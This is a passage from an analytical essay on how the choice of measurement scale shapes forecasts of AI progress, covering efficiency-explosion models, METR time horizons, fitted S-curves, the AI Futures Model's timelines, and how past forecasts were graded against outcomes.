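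The model starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. Each later doubling takes more papers, because the easy improvements come first, but there are also more researchers to write them.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed if the number triples | Time | Papers needed if the number rises by half | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
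| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |
| All | | | Forever | | 8 months |

If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, progress keeps slowing down. If it needs only one and a half times as many, growth is singular, meaning that it becomes infinite in a finite time. If it needs exactly twice as many, every doubling takes two months and growth is exponential.

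These distinctions mean more for efficiency than for intelligence. Efficiency has a true zero and a natural unit, because a system twice as efficient does the same work with half the operations. We could still take its logarithm, but the number of researchers would still depend on efficiency itself. The feedback loop is therefore a reason to prefer one scale, which a ranking of intelligence never provides.

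Even when the unit is clear, growth rates differ between kinds of AI system. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months. The computing power needed to train image-recognition systems to a fixed standard halved every 16 months, while for the video game Dota it halved every 25 days. Estimates of how quickly research gets harder are also uncertain. In image recognition, each doubling of cumulative research effort produced about 1.4 doublings of efficiency, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. In Forethought's model, anything above 1 would be enough for an explosion. These figures concern the computing power needed to train systems, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on the computing power needed to run them.

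The simple model's bigger omission is improvement in what the systems can do, which Forethought considers much more important than pure gains in efficiency. In Forethought's more general analysis, a gain in capability counts as a doubling if it raises the AI's "cognitive output" as much as doubling efficiency would. This requires estimating how many additional researchers would match a given improvement in researchers' ability, and the answer depends on the problem.

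Suppose a new model raises the chance of solving one problem from 10% to 20%, and of solving another from 0.1% to 50%. If each attempt is independent and a computer can recognise a correct answer, about two copies of the old model would match the new one on the first problem. Matching it on the second would take almost 700 copies, or more than nine doublings. If the old model had no chance of solving a problem, no number of copies would be enough. The exchange rate between old and new models therefore depends on which problems are chosen, so using efficiency to measure growth does not avoid the measurement problem as intended.

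Ord therefore says this kind of model describes an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because an AI that can improve its efficiency could also work on its intelligence. But he warns that even unlimited computing power might not produce a system better than people at everything. Much recent progress comes from training on tasks with checkable answers, and performance could level off on tasks whose answers can't be checked.

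### From effective compute to capability

*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), combines growth in efficiency with growth in hardware. The team includes Legg and Hutter, and most of its members work at Google DeepMind. They estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, investment in hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of AI algorithms by 3. Together, these factors multiply "effective compute" by about 11 a year, which they round down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion. Developers could then run 10 billion copies of an AI system for every copy that runs today, which is more copies than there are people.

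They are much less sure how this would affect the capability of the best systems. Capability will grow linearly if each equal step takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, and exponentially if capability is proportional to effective compute. They conclude that either outcome, or anything in between, is possible.

Some of that uncertainty comes from the choice of scale. In chess, exponential growth in computing power has brought linear growth in Elo ratings, which is equivalent to exponential growth in the odds of winning. Better data could show whether that relationship will continue, but not whether ratings or odds are the right measure of capability.

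Predictions about the cost of a fixed task don't depend on this choice. Genewein and colleagues calculate that even if investment stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would cut the cost of today's AI work by at least a factor of four each year. At that minimum rate, a task that costs $1 billion in computing power now would cost a little under $1,000 in ten years. The forecast could be wrong, but anyone could check it against the task's actual cost.

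To describe systems beyond human level, they fall back on Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence score, with AIXI at the top. They don't try to calculate the score, and use it only to support the idea of a continuum. The equations put no upper limit on effective compute, but the score has a maximum. As effective compute went to infinity, the score could only approach that maximum, just as a success rate approaches 100% as the time between failures goes to infinity.

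Their working description of superintelligence compares the system with people instead. In virtually every field of human activity, the system would have to outperform tens of thousands of experts working together on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. This standard would be extremely hard to test, but a system either meets it or doesn't, so nobody would need to know how many times more intelligent than a person the system is.

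## How the choice of scale changes forecasts

Rescaling a graph's data and curve together does not change the forecast. A time horizon that starts at one hour and doubles every six months reaches 64 hours after three years, whether the graph shows a curve in hours or a straight line in doublings.

Forecasters tend to look for a simple pattern on a graph, usually a straight line, and extend it. The choice of scale affects the forecast by changing which curve looks natural. A straight line on a scale of hours predicts that the hours will grow by a fixed amount each year, while a straight line on a scale of doublings predicts that they will double at regular intervals.

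### Four forecasts from three measurements

Suppose the best horizon is 1 hour, then 2 hours six months later, and 4 hours six months after that. Four forecasters try to predict when it will reach 167 hours, about one working month.

| What the forecaster expects | One year later | Five years later | Time to reach 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last gain, 2 hours per half-year, repeats | 8 hours | 24 hours | 41 years |
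| Each gain is an hour larger than the one before | 11 hours | 79 hours | 7.9 years |
| The horizon keeps doubling every six months | 16 hours | 4,096 hours | 2.7 years |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | 21 hours | Infinite | 1.9 years |

The first forecaster has to ignore that the gains have already grown from one hour to two. The second and third forecasts match all three measurements exactly. The fourth forecaster expects a change that has not started yet, which would produce singular growth, with infinitely many doublings in four and a half years.

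Another year of data might not settle the argument, because the predictions for that year range from 8 to 21 hours, and METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, would contain all of them. People may already have acted on one of the forecasts before the forecasts differ enough to test.

### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

The scale also affects which curve seems to fit best. In February 2026, Ge and colleagues argued that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. METR had considered an S-shaped curve but found that its inflection point, where yearly gains start to shrink, lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and put the inflection point at June 6, 2025, eight months before their paper.

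A likely reason for the disagreement is that the two analyses measured errors on different scales. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues chose the S-curve that minimised the squared error in minutes. An error of five minutes is larger than GPT-4's horizon, but less than 4% of GPT-5's. Ge and colleagues' method counts both errors equally, so the newest models largely determine the curve. The S-curve has a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, since METR did not choose its curve to minimise errors in minutes.

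Whether an S-curve has an inflection point depends on the scale. On a logarithmic scale, the curve has none, because its slope falls throughout. The claim that the inflection point has passed therefore applies only to gains measured in minutes.

The S-curve implies a ceiling that we can check. Such a curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection point with a horizon of 137 minutes, so the ceiling can't have been much more than twice that, or about four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was already out but was not among the 15 models, had a horizon of nearly five hours. Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours in the month the paper appeared.

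Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second model, which divides a system's ability into two parts:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b\,(1 + \gamma_2\, r).$$

Here $b$ is the ability of the underlying language model and $r$ is the contribution of reasoning training, which is zero for models without it. Each follows its own S-curve over time, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set the sizes of the two curves. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for the language model and June 2026 for reasoning.

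Because the two parts multiply, a new technology can prolong growth after an older one levels off. Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of evenly spaced S-curves. If three technologies each double in ability every year, their product grows eightfold a year. After the first levels off, the product grows fourfold a year. After the second, it grows twofold, and after the third it stops growing. In the version they prove, the percentage growth rate can only fall. In the fitted model, growth can also speed up for a while, because the 1 in the formula lets reasoning start at zero.

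The two-part model gives much the same forecast as METR's exponential until early July 2026, then levels off. Doubling GPT-5's horizon every seven months gives about 7 hours by that date. In the two-part model, each part has by then passed half its ceiling, so neither can double again and the horizon can never reach 28 hours, four times the July figure. METR's November update put the horizon at about one work week, which is above that limit.

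The forecast from the old exponential trend was also too low. Cotra noted early in 2026 that the trend since 2019 implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year.

Ge and colleagues could reply that their plateau was conditional, since they wrote that new breakthroughs could sustain exponential growth and left experts to judge whether any were coming. Perhaps one arrived in 2026. But unless we can identify a breakthrough from evidence other than the horizon, their model is compatible with both a plateau and continued growth. Their argument that a close exponential fit is weak evidence about the future is stronger, and they presented their model as a plausible alternative, not as a precise forecast.

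### A forecast built on time horizons

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses such a scale to forecast dates. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. The model first predicts the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff.

The forecasters start by extending the trend in time horizons on METR's graph. They guess what horizon an Automated Coder would need and read off the date when the trend reaches it. They then adjust for a likely slowdown in the growth of computing power and staff, and for AI's contribution to AI research. They also allow for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, even without AI's contribution.

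Their argument for this last assumption is that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. The horizon will then be infinite, and an exponential never reaches infinity, so the trend must at some point grow faster than exponentially. However, we can't tell from this argument when that will happen. The horizon could double at a steady rate for another twenty years before the doublings sped up, in which case an exponential would give a better forecast for the next five years.

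The forecast date for the Automated Coder depends heavily on whether growth is assumed to be exponential or super-exponential. With the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, switching from super-exponential to exponential growth delayed the date by five years, to 2034. Using the faster doubling time of about four months brought it back to 2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that changing the setting for how much easier each doubling gets could move the date from 2028 to 2049. It offers a model with 8 adjustable settings instead of 33.

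The other difficulty is choosing the threshold. Kokotajlo asked whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. A hundred years is 1,200 times as long as a month, or about ten doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, that takes about three and a half years. If it instead grew by the same number of hours every year, the 100-year threshold would take about 1,200 times as long to reach as the one-month threshold. Under exponential growth, then, even a very poor guess about the threshold changes the forecast relatively little. This holds only if some finite horizon is enough, because exponential growth never reaches an infinite one.

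*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the threshold forward by about six months. The forecasters also adopted METR's revised tasks, added new models and shortened their estimates of the doubling time. By August their median dates had moved about two years earlier.

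| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

These shifts are small compared with the uncertainty. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

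The December model had moved the dates in the opposite direction. With Lifland's settings, the earlier *AI 2027* model predicted a superhuman coder, a similar but somewhat more demanding milestone, in January 2027, while the new one predicted December 2031. Most of the difference came from changes to the modelling, including a correction for research getting harder, rather than from new data about AI.

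*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) concedes that time horizons have "huge weaknesses" as a basis for forecasts, because the threshold is unknown and super-exponential growth is disputed. It adds two other starting points, AI companies' revenue and the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. All three gave Kokotajlo similar dates. He took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident, since he had guessed the settings without calculating the results. The update also admits that the forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards settings that confirmed their existing views.

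Despite the agreement, the model seems to have underestimated how much AI would speed up progress in the near term. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive version of the August model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

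They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down, meaning an AI that a company would prefer to the best human research team. They tried several simple extrapolations, each with its own default curve. A straight line through AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, gives July or September 2027. An exponential through the speed-up that staff report gives mid-2028. Restricting the full model to simulations that match METR's estimate gives February 2027.

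The range is narrow for such different quantities, but all the methods extend a recent acceleration that may have a temporary cause. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), the economist Karthik Tadepalli suggests that growth in the computing power available for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration. He also objects to the next step in the forecast, a 35–65% chance that AI will match or surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028. METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research. People who expect slower progress often accept that this automation is coming, but think that other fields will lack the data needed to train AI.

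### Eighteen months of forecasts

Doubtful scales might still produce good forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared predictions from the previous 18 months with what had happened. He reported that the public and superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

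| Question | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

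The first two errors are in percentage points, the third is in hours and the last is in dollars, so we can't compare their sizes directly, only how early each result arrived. Todd expected 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and counts the actual result as more than three years early. Revenue passed the superforecasters' figure at least five months early. A forecast of a benchmark score is therefore easier to grade if it includes a date for each of several scores.

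An odd scale is a less plausible explanation for errors in revenue forecasts, because a dollar means the same thing to the forecaster and the accountant. Revenue forecasts were also too low, which suggests that forecasters underestimated something real about AI's growth. However, Todd's own median forecast for revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may prove too high, and most forecasters were right to expect little effect so far on GDP and employment.

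Todd blames two mistakes for his low scores. He was unsure whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't fully appreciate that, on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. His first instinct was to compare it with a rise from 10% to 12%.

His corrected rule works well only for low scores. If every doubling is an equal step, the step after 40% to 80% leads to an impossible 160%. Measuring progress in odds avoids this problem. A rise from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds of a right answer, and a rise from 10% to 20% multiplies them by 2.25, so the two steps are similar. A rise from 40% to 80% multiplies the odds by six, a much larger step. A forecaster who had used either doublings or odds would have expected faster growth from a low score than a forecaster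 who added the same number of points every year.

So the record gives some support to extending recent trends on a logarithmic scale, even when nobody can show that the scale measures capability. That support covers only short periods. In the worked example, steady doubling leads to 16 hours after a year and accelerating doubling to 21, so accurate forecasts over 18 months would tell us little about which to trust for ten years. The forecasting questions were also not independent. One fast trend in AI could make a dozen forecasts too low at once, and those misses would be closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve.

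The choice of forecasts also matters. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows the loudest public predictions, and by August only one of the five it had settled had come true. The failures included predictions that AI would write 90% of code and become smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Counting hits and misses treats a prediction that is one month late the same as one that is twenty years late. Todd considers how late the predictions were, so he is more generous to company leaders. He thinks anyone who took "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

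### Dated events

Forecasters can avoid capability scales by predicting when AI will achieve a specific result. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that experts in 2022 expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030. Google DeepMind's system reached the gold-medal standard in 2025 with 35 points out of 42. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and Todd says AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

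When two forecasts predict the date of an event, their errors are both in years, so they are easy to compare, and no order-preserving rescaling of capability scores can change them. But waiting for an event gives forecasters little warning, because a system one year away from solving its first famous problem has solved as many as a system fifty years away. Forecasters usually go back to benchmarks to estimate how close an event is.

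The wording of an event can affect a forecast as much as the choice of scale. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which researchers estimated when machines would outperform people at every task and when every human occupation could be fully automated. The median answers were 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second, although a machine that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job. Researchers also gave different answers when they estimated the probability of an event by a given year than when they estimated the year in which it would reach a given probability.

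A detailed scenario combines many such predictions and can be graded by its pace. If events that should have taken six months take eight, the world is moving at 75% of the predicted speed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put the pace at about 65% when they gave each category of predictions equal weight, but the mean across individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%. The estimate again depends on the choice of weights. By August the overall estimate was 70–90%, yet the scenario had underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. It predicted $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

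### Economic value

Revenue has a true zero, and companies have strong reasons to record it accurately. It also covers any work that customers will pay for, including work that no benchmark tests. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project put the revenue of leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold each year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031.

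The forecasters find this calculation somewhat silly, because every earlier technology industry that grew so quickly eventually levelled off. Dollars are a sound unit, but choosing them doesn't determine how growth will continue. By August, Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, and the forecasters assumed that growth would slow to between five- and sevenfold a year. A thousandfold increase takes three years at tenfold annual growth and more than four at fivefold.

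Revenue can also change when AI does not. A company that halves its prices and sells the same amount of work loses half its revenue. Revenue rises if a company moves computing power from research to serving customers. Using revenue to predict when an Automated Coder will arrive also requires guessing how much a company with such a system would earn.

### The speed-up in a particular job

A narrower option is to forecast how much AI helps with one kind of work. The August update favours "coding uplift", which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. The threshold is easier to estimate for uplift than for time horizon, because an AI that can replace every programmer at a company should produce a very large speed-up, which Kokotajlo put at 20-fold.

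Measuring today's speed-up is harder. METR's study of developers found that AI made them 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated a fourfold speed-up, but people may overestimate their own productivity. Kokotajlo settled on twofold. His forecast assumes that the uplift minus one, which is zero when AI gives no help, doubles every five months. To reach a twentyfold speed-up, it has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings and gives a date of May 2028. Starting from METR's upper figure would move the date to May 2029, and starting from the Anthropic estimate would move it to September 2027.

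Even here, the forecast depends on the choice of curve. Subtracting one from the speed-up is reasonable, but one could also expect the speed-up itself to grow exponentially. If it starts at twofold and is rising today as fast as in Kokotajlo's forecast, it doubles every ten months and reaches 20-fold in May 2029, a year later than he forecasts. If it instead keeps rising by the same amount each month, it reaches 20-fold in 2037.
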